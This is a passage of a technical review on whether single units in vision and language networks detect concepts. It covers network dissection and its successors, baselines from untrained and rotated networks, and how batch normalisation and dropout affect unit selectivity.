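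To study width, the team tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on scenes. The wider network had many more detectors and matched more distinct concepts, but its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. The team also removed the fully connected layers, so width may not be the only cause of these differences.

Increasing the number of units further, to 1,024 and then 2,048, did not add a significant number of new concepts. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, more concepts may not help it recognise scenes, or Broden may lack labels for what the extra units detect.

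### A segmentation model in place of human labels

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced Broden with a segmentation model, a separate network that labels every pixel of a picture. Because it can label any photograph, the team no longer needed pictures that people had marked. They could test a network on new photographs from the same collection as its training pictures, or on pictures that a network had generated.

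The new list has 1,825 concepts, but it is less varied than that number suggests, because 1,452 of them are object parts, and most of those are just the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. Scenes and textures are no longer on the list.

The team also raised the share of positions that count as active from 0.5 to 1 per cent and kept the cut-off at an IoU of 0.04. For a concept that covers 2 per cent of the pixels, a unit now passes if about 12 per cent of its active area falls on the concept, down from 19 per cent. The counts from 2017 and 2020 are therefore not directly comparable.

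In VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained here on 365 scene categories, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer objects (28) but more parts (25), along with 9 materials and 8 colours. Object detectors were most common at the end of the network, and part detectors slightly before it.

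In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, by contrast, units matched the most objects and parts in a middle layer, and matched more parts than whole objects. These units help to draw objects rather than recognise them, so a unit matches "oven" if it is active where the finished picture shows an oven.

The segmentation model also makes mistakes, and its average IoU with human labels is only 23.4 per cent for objects and 28.8 per cent for parts. A unit that detects an object correctly may score badly because the model misses that object, and a unit that makes the same mistakes as the model may score too well.

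La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labelled 512 units of a scene network twice, once using outlines from a newer segmentation model that accepts any list of words and once using human outlines of the same pictures. Each label could combine up to three concepts, such as "cat or dog". At the units' strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones, but the two sets of labels shared only 56 per cent of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". Still, a unit's label can depend on the source of the outlines even when the scores are similar.

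### When the right concept is not on the list

Network dissection can only give a unit a label that is in Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if people would recognise the concept at once. A low count of labelled units may therefore mean that few units in the network detect recognisable concepts, or that some detect concepts Broden doesn't include.

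The opposite mistake, in which a unit gets a wrong label because the right one is missing, is harder to notice. One unit that La Rosa and Gilpin examined seemed to respond to shop windows, which weren't on their list of concepts, and its best label was "trade name". When they added the missing concepts, the label changed and the IoU rose.

The result depends on the test pictures as well as the words used to label them. La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a network trained only to recognise bird species. Using everyday scenes labelled by people, they found a unit that matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, more than eight times the usual cut-off. Pool tables are irrelevant to recognising birds, so the unit presumably responded to some shape or colour that pool tables share with something in the bird photographs. A high IoU shows that a unit responds to a concept in the test pictures, but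 not that the network learned the concept.

### Labels without a fixed list

One way around the list is to let a program write a description. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three people described each unit after seeing the regions that activated it most in 15 pictures. The team trained a captioning model on these descriptions and called the method MILAN. It chooses the description with the highest score:

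score = log p(description given the regions) − 0.2 × log p(description)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions. The second lowers the score of phrases that would be common for any unit, so the method chooses "splashes of water" over something vaguer. On four networks kept out of the training data, the method's agreement with human descriptions was between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for network dissection (higher is better).

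MILAN can find concepts that Broden's labels couldn't express, such as grass near animals. But it depends on the descriptions it was trained on instead of a list of concepts, and it labeled one unit's pictures of brass instruments "noodle dishes". For a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units using CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each test picture. It then records the unit's average activation on each picture and picks the word that best fits the pictures with the highest activations. Nobody has to collect descriptions or outline anything in the pictures, and labelling five layers of a ResNet took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for network dissection.

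One test of the labels used output units, which are localist by design and whose correct labels are known in advance. In a scene network, 267 of the 365 output units had names that appear in Broden, so a perfect label was available for each of them. Choosing from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58 per cent of these units and network dissection for 44 per cent. The test is a little unfair to network dissection, because an output unit produces one number for the whole picture and has no map to compare with an outline.

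CLIP-Dissect averages each activation map into one number, which discards where in the picture the unit responds and makes local patterns harder to identify. It can also name things that the test pictures don't contain. Using a set of small pictures without any birds, it correctly named 22 of 59 output units for bird species, including a heron unit whose strongest responses were to dolphins and dinosaurs. The heron label came from what CLIP had learned about which pictures resemble herons, so such a label is better seen as a guess about what the unit would respond to.

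More recent methods search for pictures that could prove a label wrong or improve it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs the pictures that activate a unit most with similar pictures that barely activate it. A model that can process images then describes what appears in the first group but not the second. If a unit responds to dogs' collars, pictures of dogs without collars should rule out the label "dog".

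*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) runs a language model and an image generator in a loop for ten rounds. The language model proposes a concept, the generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better concept. The search starts from the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but for 25 per cent of units the chosen label was not one of them. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

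This restricts the candidate concepts less than the earlier methods do, but it favors whatever activates the unit most. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that if a unit responds to several unrelated things, the search may find only one of them.

Single labels still don't fit units well, even with a better vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues compared eight labelling methods on a late layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They scored each label by the correlation, across all test pictures, between the unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept, as estimated by a separate model. The average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for network dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.24 for the best method. A correctly labelled grandmother cell would score close to 1 if the estimates were perfect. They do contain errors, which matter more for rare concepts, but correlations this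 low suggest that one concept describes only a small part of what a typical unit in that layer responds to.

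## Do untrained networks contain concept detectors too?

An untrained network still responds to images. Its filters hold random weights, but some patterns produce stronger responses than others, so a method that looks for concept detectors may find some even though the network has learned nothing. To find out how many, researchers measure a random-weight baseline by repeating the measurement they made on the trained network on one with the same design but random weights.

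### What random weights control for

Part of any unit's score comes from the network's design, because even a random convolutional filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears. The pictures also contribute. Skies are mostly smooth and bright, so a random filter that responds to smooth, bright regions will overlap with "sky" much more than chance would predict. Finally, each unit gets the best match from 1,197 labels, so a layer of 256 units has 306,432 chances to find a good match, whether or not it has been trained.

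Few units would probably pass the cut-off by luck alone. In the earlier tulip example, a unit unrelated to tulips had an IoU of about 0.004, a tenth of the cut-off. An untrained unit that passes has more likely matched a simple visual property that goes with the concept, such as a colour.

### Dissecting an untrained AlexNet

Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights in two comparisons of the last convolutional layer. It had the fewest unique detectors in both, among 14 networks of various designs and among 15 based on AlexNet. Ten of those 15 had learned without human labels, and all ten had more detectors than the untrained network. The one with the fewest of the ten had been trained to put video frames in order.

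The paper shows the untrained network only as a bar in each chart, without a count or a list of its concepts. It also doesn't test untrained versions of the larger networks. ResNet's last layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's, so an untrained ResNet might well match more concepts than an untrained AlexNet. The comparison shows that training AlexNet produces detectors, but we can't tell from it how many of ResNet's detectors required training.

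The training curve shows that object and part detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 steps, so the layer had few or none while its weights were still close to random.

Zhou and colleagues also followed six individual units. One matched snowy mountains as early as step 2,446. Two others first matched roads, then one came to match cars and the other airplanes, perhaps because both usually stand on tarmac. The project page of MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, describes this as a general change from low-level patterns or simple concepts to complex ones. But the papers report no sign that units in this layer matched textures or materials before they matched objects, and "road" already counts as an object in Broden.

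The similar detector totals in the three retrained copies of AlexNet show that the result did not depend on one starting point. They are weaker evidence that training created the detectors, because untrained networks of the same design might also have similar totals. The early part of the training curve is more informative on that question.

### Face units in networks that have never seen a face

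Some researchers have nevertheless reported highly selective units in untrained networks. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) investigated whether a brain could have face-selective neurons before any visual experience. They built 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights and showed them greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with 200 of each kind, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position.

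A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to every other class (p < 0.001). On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion, or about 0.6 per cent. If no unit's response truly depended on class, only about 22 would respond significantly more strongly to faces than to chairs by chance, and fewer still would do so for faces over all five other classes.

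The units also responded more strongly to faces from four new sets of pictures, and less strongly when the faces were scrambled or upside down. On an index that compares average responses to faces and to other things, they scored about as high as 158 neurons recorded from monkeys. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, had already reported such units in an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the finding to other objects and reports units that keep their preference when the object is seen from a different side.

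These results conflict with network dissection less than they seem to, because the criterion for a face unit is much easier to meet. The test shows that a unit responds more to faces, but the preference can be weak. With 200 pictures in each class, a unit can reach a p-value of 0.001 if a randomly chosen face activates it more than a randomly chosen chair about 60 per cent of the time. That figure would be 50 per cent for a unit with no preference and close to 100 per cent for a grandmother cell for faces.

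Baek and colleagues also define "unit" differently. They count each position in an activation map separately, so one filter provides 13 × 13 = 169 units, whereas network dissection treats the whole map as one unit. Their 250 face units were spread across the filters, at about one per filter, and a filter that preferred faces at only one of 169 positions would hardly count as a face detector in network dissection. Since the faces all appeared in roughly the same place, some positions may simply have lined up with a typical pattern of light and dark. But Baek and colleagues report that the units tolerated a fairly wide range of shifts, sizes and rotations, so alignment is probably not the whole explanation.

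They also tested whether the responses could be used to recognize faces. A classifier trained on 465 face units could tell faces from other pictures nearly as well as one trained on the whole layer. But the information about faces wasn't confined to those units. A classifier trained on units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs did about as well, since a weak response from those units is also a clue.

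Baek and colleagues trained the network on three image collections: ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet without recognisable faces, and ImageNet with faces added as a separate category. Training with the added faces made the face units more selective and improved face detection, although fewer units passed the test than before training. Training without faces made the units less selective than in the untrained network and worsened face detection.

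More surprisingly, training on ordinary ImageNet also made them less selective, even though many of its photographs include people. ImageNet has no category for faces, so distinguishing faces from everything else is less useful for the task. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that a concept's usefulness for the task matters more than its frequency.

### Do untrained networks have a sense of number?

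A dispute about number-selective units shows how much can depend on a statistical test. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network on ImageNet and then showed it 336 pictures, each containing between 1 and 30 dots. They used three styles of picture so that a unit couldn't count as number-selective just by responding to, for example, the total area of the dots. Each combination of style and number had seven pictures.

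A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number of dots (p < 0.01) but not with style, and if the effect of number did not differ significantly between styles. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer (again counting each position separately), 3,601, or 9.6 per cent, met these criteria. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons recorded from monkeys. A small network given only these units' responses was 81 per cent accurate at classifying whether two pictures had the same number of dots.

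Nasr and colleagues concluded that number detectors emerge in a network trained only to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, then applied the same test to a network of the same design with random weights, and 12.8 per cent of the units passed. Training on objects therefore isn't needed to produce units that pass this test. Gwangsu Kim and others also reported number-selective units in untrained networks in 2021, but took them as evidence that a basic sense of number can arise without learning.

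Zhang and Wu thought the units were an artefact of using too few pictures. When they raised the number of pictures per combination from 7 to 20, the share of passing units in the object-trained network fell from 9.6 to about 2 per cent. At 80 pictures, no units passed. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

The larger test shows that the units' responses also depend on style, but not that they carry no information about number, so it doesn't quite support their conclusion that the network has no number sense. A unit that responded to neither number nor style would pass about 1 per cent of the time by chance, however many pictures they used. A share of 9.6 per cent is well above that, and a share of zero is below it. The share was probably zero because two of the three conditions require an effect *not* to be significant. With more pictures, even a slight influence of style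 becomes significant and disqualifies the unit.

When Zhang and Wu trained the same design to name the number of dots, 68.4 per cent of its units passed the stricter test, and about 60 per cent still passed with 100 pictures per combination. Even this network had not learned number in general, though. Its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent when the dots varied 50 per cent more in size than in training.

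In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what training on photographs adds if it barely changes the number of passing units. They compared 20 untrained copies of AlexNet with 20 trained on ImageNet, using the same criterion as Nasr and colleagues. They also trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer to compare pairs of pictures. In one task, the classifier had to choose the picture with more dots. In a harder task, it had to choose the picture with the higher *proportion* of white dots among black and white ones.

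In the harder task, choosing by the number of white dots sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, three white dots out of six is a higher proportion than four out of twelve, but a smaller number. The table separates these cases from those in which number and proportion agree.

| Measurement | Untrained AlexNet | Trained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Selectivity index of those units | 0.569 | 0.948 |
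| Choosing the picture with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Choosing the higher proportion, cues agree | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Choosing the higher proportion, cues conflict | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Training slightly reduces the number of selective units but makes the remaining ones much more selective, so the count alone is misleading. The classifiers' scores on the easier tasks also barely change. Training helps when number and proportion conflict, where the untrained network does no better than guessing. In all 12 network designs that Cho and colleagues tested, training also made the patterns of activity for number and proportion more distinct from each other. Counting selective units would miss this change because it is in how the layer as a whole represents the two quantities.

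The conflict score can be misleading on its own. A network trained on pictures of random noise scored 72.5 per cent when the cues conflicted, higher than the network trained on photographs. But it scored only 52.3 per cent when the cues agreed, so it wasn't better at judging proportions overall.

### Interpretable features in random language models

The same problem has turned up in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

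To measure whether a feature was interpretable, they had another language model describe it after seeing text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature. If its judgements were accurate, the feature got a high score.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored higher. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that replaced each word's input with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything.

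The scores did not reflect how simple the features were. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words or word fragments. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A feature that responds only to the word "tulip" is easy to describe, and a random network can preserve the difference between "tulip" and other words without having learned anything about tulips. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, since text already consists of distinct items that each appear rarely.

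If they are right, random networks should do worse when the useful concepts aren't visible in single items of the input. In chess, for instance, a knight attacking two pieces at once is a relation between several pieces. They cite an earlier experiment on chess games that fits this prediction, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

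In photographs, colours and simple textures are probably the nearest equivalent to single words. We might therefore expect an untrained vision network to have more units that match "blue" or "striped" than units that match "bed". The early part of the training curve also suggests this.

### Which concepts need training?

Baek and colleagues searched their untrained networks for units selective for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and found them for only 39. One was the gazania, a flower with petals around a dark centre. A category tended to have more selective units if its pictures produced patterns of activity in the layer that were similar to each other and different from those of other categories (the correlation was 0.585). Untrained networks seem to pick out things that have a simple layout and look much the same in every picture. Faces fit that description, but most objects don't,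 because people photograph them from many angles and against many backgrounds.

The network's design also matters. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to name the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, a task where guessing is right about 3.3 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 21.4 per cent of the time with an untrained AlexNet, but only 3.4 per cent with an untrained EfficientNet, a more recent convolutional design. After the networks were trained on photographs, accuracy ranged from 27.6 to 34.9 per cent across all 12 designs. The face experiments also used AlexNet, so other untrained networks may have fewer face units.

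Not every kind of training helps. When Cho and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with the labels shuffled, the score for naming the number of dots fell to 4.9 per cent, far below the untrained network's score. Changing the weights isn't enough by itself, so a trained network with more detectors than an untrained one must have learned something relevant.

The number of units that pass a test is a poor measure of what training adds if the test only requires a statistically significant preference. Untrained networks had more face-selective and number-selective units than trained ones, although the units in trained networks were often more selective. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how accurately the best unit in each network separated faces from other pictures. A dissection study could similarly report the highest IoU for each concept in both networks, as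 well as the number of units above 0.04.

Recognising a particular person is harder than telling a face from a chair, and untrained networks are poor at it. In *Challenging the Classical View*, researchers trained a classifier on an untrained network's features, using photographs of people from two angles, and tested it on photographs from a third. It identified between 6 and 14 per cent of the faces correctly, depending on the layer, and recognised facial expressions at close to chance. An untrained network's weak preference for faces in general therefore falls far short of a grandmother cell, which would respond to one particular person.

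## Are single units special, or would any direction in the layer do as well?

Training gives a network concept detectors, but single units may not be the right place to look for them. A layer also has countless other directions, each a weighted combination of its units. If most of these directions match a concept as well as a single unit does, then a unit that detects dogs is not special.

### The case for random directions

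Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that units have no special status. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by finding the test pictures that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions. They ranked the pictures by one of two quantities:

unit 5: activation of unit 5

random direction: v₁ × activation of unit 1 + v₂ × activation of unit 2 + … , with random weights v

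Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in AlexNet and in a network trained to read handwritten digits. In the digit network, the pictures that activated one unit most strongly shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top pictures for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top pictures also seemed to belong together for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activity as a whole. They likened the layer to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, in which directions have meaning but single numbers probably don't.

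The evidence from Szegedy and colleagues was thin. They judged the pictures by eye, showed only a few examples, and didn't count how many units or directions looked meaningful. Looking only at the pictures that score highest along a direction is also especially likely to make a random direction seem meaningful. Similar pictures produce similar activity in a trained layer, so whichever group of similar pictures lies furthest along the direction will fill the top places. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't explain how the layer behaves on the rest of the pictures.

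Zhou and colleagues later found a case of this in AlexNet. The pictures that most activated one combination of units consistently showed heads, but the combination had a lower IoU for heads over the whole Broden collection than the best single unit did.

### Rotating a layer without losing anything

Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for units that match concepts. Either almost any direction in the layer is meaningful, including those of the units, or meaningful directions are rare and training lines them up with the units. They tested these explanations with a random-rotation baseline, in which they rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random and dissected it again. The rotated layer should have about as many concept detectors as the original, though perhaps for different concepts, if all directions are alike, and fewer if the unit axes are special.

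A layer with only two units, one for dogs and one for cars, shows what a rotation does. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

sum axis = (dog + car) / √2

difference axis = (dog − car) / √2

| Picture | Dog unit | Car unit | Sum axis | Difference axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

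The sum axis has the same value for a dog as for a car, so it doesn't distinguish them. The difference axis does, but it is zero both when the picture shows a dog and a car and when it shows neither. Together, the two axes contain the same information as the original units. Adding them and dividing by √2 gives back the dog unit, and subtracting the difference axis from the sum axis and dividing by √2 gives back the car unit.

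For the real layer, the rotation is a 256 × 256 matrix of weights, Q. If f(x) is the layer's activity at one position in picture x, the rotated activity is r = Qf(x). Each rotated unit is a mixture of all 256 original units, with weights whose squares add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. In the two-unit example, the difference axis could still count as a dog detector because its highest values are for dogs. In a mixture of 256 units, the dog unit typically adds only about 1/16 of its response to any one rotated unit, and the other units can easily outweigh that, even when the response is strong.

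The rotation loses no information, because the transposed table Qᵀ reverses it: QᵀQf(x) = f(x). If g stands for all the later layers, the original network's output is g(f(x)). Now define new later layers that first undo the rotation:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

If the later layers first undo the rotation, they compute g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). The output is the same for every picture, so the accuracy is too. Any change in the number of detectors therefore comes from the choice of axes, not from a change in what the layer can distinguish.

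### Four out of five detectors disappear

In AlexNet trained on scenes, the rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. Zhou and colleagues also tried partial rotations, which turn the axes only part of the way to Q, and found fewer detectors the further they turned them. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories and one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

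The researchers also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer without the rotation being undone. They kept the convolutional layers of the scene network, then reset and retrained its three fully connected layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original axes and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones. Rotating a layer can therefore remove most of its concept detectors with almost no effect on the network's accuracy.

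Szegedy and colleagues were right that the layer as a whole holds the information, but the drop is strong evidence against their claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions. Network dissection looks only at each unit's highest values, so it might miss concepts that match a rotated unit's strongly negative values. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) mentions this restriction to positive activations as a limit of earlier methods. The restriction can't explain the whole drop, though. Reversing a random direction gives another random direction, so counting both ends would, on average, at most double the number of detectors in the rotated layer, to no more than 40 per cent of the original number.

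The drop doesn't measure how selective the original units were. In the earlier example, where tulips cover 2 per cent of all pixels, a unit with an IoU of 0.05 has about 24 per cent of its active area on tulips. If rotation lowered the IoU to 0.03, the share would fall to about 15 per cent, and the unit would no longer count as a detector. A layer of such units could lose all its detectors in a rotation even though none had been very selective.

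Rotating a sparse code would also reduce the number of detectors, because it spreads activity from a few units to many. The experiment is therefore evidence against a fully distributed code in which the unit axes are arbitrary, but it can't distinguish a sparse code from a localist one. Random directions are also a fairly weak comparison, and a direction chosen to fit a concept might do better than any unit.

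### Do different networks settle on the same axes?

Network dissection depends on Broden's labels, so the rotated layer might have matched concepts that weren't on the list. Comparing units between networks avoids this problem because it doesn't require labels. If a layer's axes are arbitrary, we have no reason to expect one network's units to resemble another's more than rotated units do.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether single units are special in networks trained on natural images or sounds and in recordings from several brain systems. They used one set of pictures or sounds to pair each unit in one system with the most similar unit in another, then measured how well the pairs agreed on new pictures or sounds. They repeated the comparison after rotating one system's axes, so that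 each axis mixed several units. The original axes agreed better than rotated ones between people, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks. They call such axes "privileged" and report that these axes also need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than rotated ones.

Agreement between networks can be better than random and still be poor. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and looked for the one-to-one pairing of units that gave the best agreement. Agreement stayed far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. Except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs agreed less than untrained pairs, perhaps because untrained units mostly respond to the same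 simple properties, such as brightness.

Brown and colleagues concluded that networks don't converge on a single set of axes. This is compatible with the findings of Khosla and colleagues, who tested only whether units agree better between networks than rotated axes do. When Brown and colleagues gave the second network the first one's early layers and kept them fixed, the later units agreed much better, so part of the difference between networks comes from how their early layers happen to develop.

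de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models. They compared one model with each of the others, using the activity that 627 sentences produced. The average correlation between paired units was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but it appeared in every comparison. The original axes also predicted human brain responses to the sentences slightly better than rotated ones. Rotations chosen to maximise the agreement did far better than the original axes. In vision networks, by contrast, the original axes are much closer to the best possible rotation.

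These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a unit has a single meaning. De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can be privileged without representing only one thing. For example, a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes would count as evidence for privileged axes if a similar unit turned up in every network.

### Why training might favour the unit axes

The most obvious reason to expect single units to be special is that a network applies its nonlinearity, which usually replaces negative totals with zero, to one unit at a time. With a suitable bias, a dog unit can output zero for anything that only vaguely resembles a dog, so later layers receive a clean signal. If the evidence for dogs were spread over many units, the nonlinearity couldn't remove the weak, misleading part of the combined signal, because it never acts on the combination. *Toy Models of Superposition*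 (2022) describes a privileged basis as a set of axes that features are encouraged to align with, but adds that features often don't.

It matters a good deal whether the rotation comes before or after the nonlinearity. Bau and colleagues rotated the activity after the nonlinearity. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can learn weights that undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues instead rotated a layer's activity before the nonlinearity, so the network set the negative values of the rotated units to zero.

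With the dog and car units, a picture of a car has a value of 0.71 on the sum axis and −0.71 on the difference axis, and the nonlinearity replaces the −0.71 with 0. An ambiguous picture that activates both original units at 0.5 has a value of 0 on the difference axis and also has 0.71 on the sum axis. The later layers therefore receive the same values for both pictures.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that sorted pictures into ten categories with 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained all the later layers, then did the same for the second layer, and so on. Retraining couldn't make up for the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Rotating only one layer caused a smaller but still significant loss, which was greater for later layers. The axes along which the nonlinearity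 acts are important to what the network computes.

Bird tested the cause more directly by changing the nonlinearity. He trained small autoencoders with an activation function that acts along chosen directions instead of along the unit axes. One network had 24 units and 48 chosen directions. He swept a narrow cone through the space between pairs of these directions and measured the share of pictures whose activity fell inside it. The activity clustered around the chosen directions or their opposites only after training, and it never clustered around the unit axes.

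The layer Bird examined had no activation function directly before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights. His result is good evidence that the nonlinearity can cause alignment, at least in small networks. But clustering around an axis doesn't make that axis a concept detector, since pictures of several unrelated things can cluster around it.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether the usual axes also help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks to classify small pictures. Some were also trained to match the axes of a reference network in one layer, and others to differ from them as much as possible. The networks trained to match were more accurate, whichever layer was used, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This fits the argument in *Contravariance Theory*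 (2026) that privileged axes result from the constraints of the task. However, Srivastava and colleagues' measure of alignment also depends on what the layer as a whole represents, so some of the less accurate networks may have learned information less useful for the task, rather than the same information on different axes.

The nonlinearity can't be the only cause, because units also specialise in layers without one. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used vision networks to predict one person's brain responses to photographs. They kept only the units that contributed most to the prediction and compared them with the same number of rotated units. The original units predicted better in several vision transformers, a newer type of network that isn't convolutional, even though the layers have no nonlinearity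 at their output. Specialisation also depended on training, since networks of the same design had more specialised units after training on captions or without labels than after training on ImageNet categories.

Robinson and Bonner suggest that the training method may be responsible. Adam, a common training method, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats the unit axes differently from other directions. de Varda and colleagues suggest the same for language models. They also measured the axes in layers without a nonlinearity. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. But Adam can't explain Bird's result, because Bird deliberately used a method that treats all directions alike.

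### Batch normalisation and dropout

If alignment depends on how a network is trained, small changes in training should affect the number of detectors. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet, for example, greatly reduced the number. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the average activation over a batch of pictures, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this evens out differences in scale between units, which would make it easier for the axes to rotate during training.

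This explanation is incomplete, since batch normalisation normalises each unit separately and leaves the correlations between units in place. The nonlinearity also still acts on each unit separately. Batch normalisation does not always leave a network with few detectors, since ResNet and DenseNet, the two designs with the most unique detectors, both use it.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how much information about particular classes each unit carries by switching off one unit at a time and recording the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. A large drop means the network relies on the unit for that class. Switching off random directions caused smaller drops, which is further evidence that the unit axes are special. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, batch normalisation reduced the drops from switching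 off single units in every convolutional layer, so information about each class was spread more widely.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and AlexNet normally uses it only in the fully connected layers. When the dissection team trained a copy without it, the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and accuracy fell from 50.0 to 49.2 per cent. Dropout in the fully connected layers therefore seems to encourage object detectors in the last convolutional layer.

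In a 2018 experiment, dropout turned off a random half of the last convolutional layer's units in each training batch. After training, that layer had far fewer interpretable units, and no single unit mattered much for any class. This is expected, because the network's output can't depend reliably on, for example, a single bed-detecting unit that is off half the time, so training favours spreading the evidence for beds over several units. Dropout also lowered accuracy by 2 per cent. In the layer below, where all the units stayed on, single units mattered more for particular classes than they did without dropout.

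## How reliably does a concept unit tell its concept from everything else?

A unit can lie along a special axis of its layer and still be poor at detecting any concept. It may miss most examples of the concept or respond to many other things. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about rather similar units, largely because they counted these errors differently. The strictest standard comes from small networks that remember words, in which some units make no errors.

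### Units that respond to a single letter

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory at once. The hidden units in a recurrent network feed their activity back to each other from one step to the next. The network learned localist units for letters and whole words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, shows that one of its 200 hidden units responded selectively to the word "cot".

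Their explanation is that distributed patterns become ambiguous when a network adds them together. In this invented example, four units represent four words:

| Word | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| pin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each word is easy to identify on its own. But "cot" and "dog" together give 1 1 1 1, and so do "pin" and "bus", so a network that stores only the sum can't distinguish the two pairs. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. It doesn't arise if each word has its own unit. In an example from the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY can all be active at once without ambiguity.

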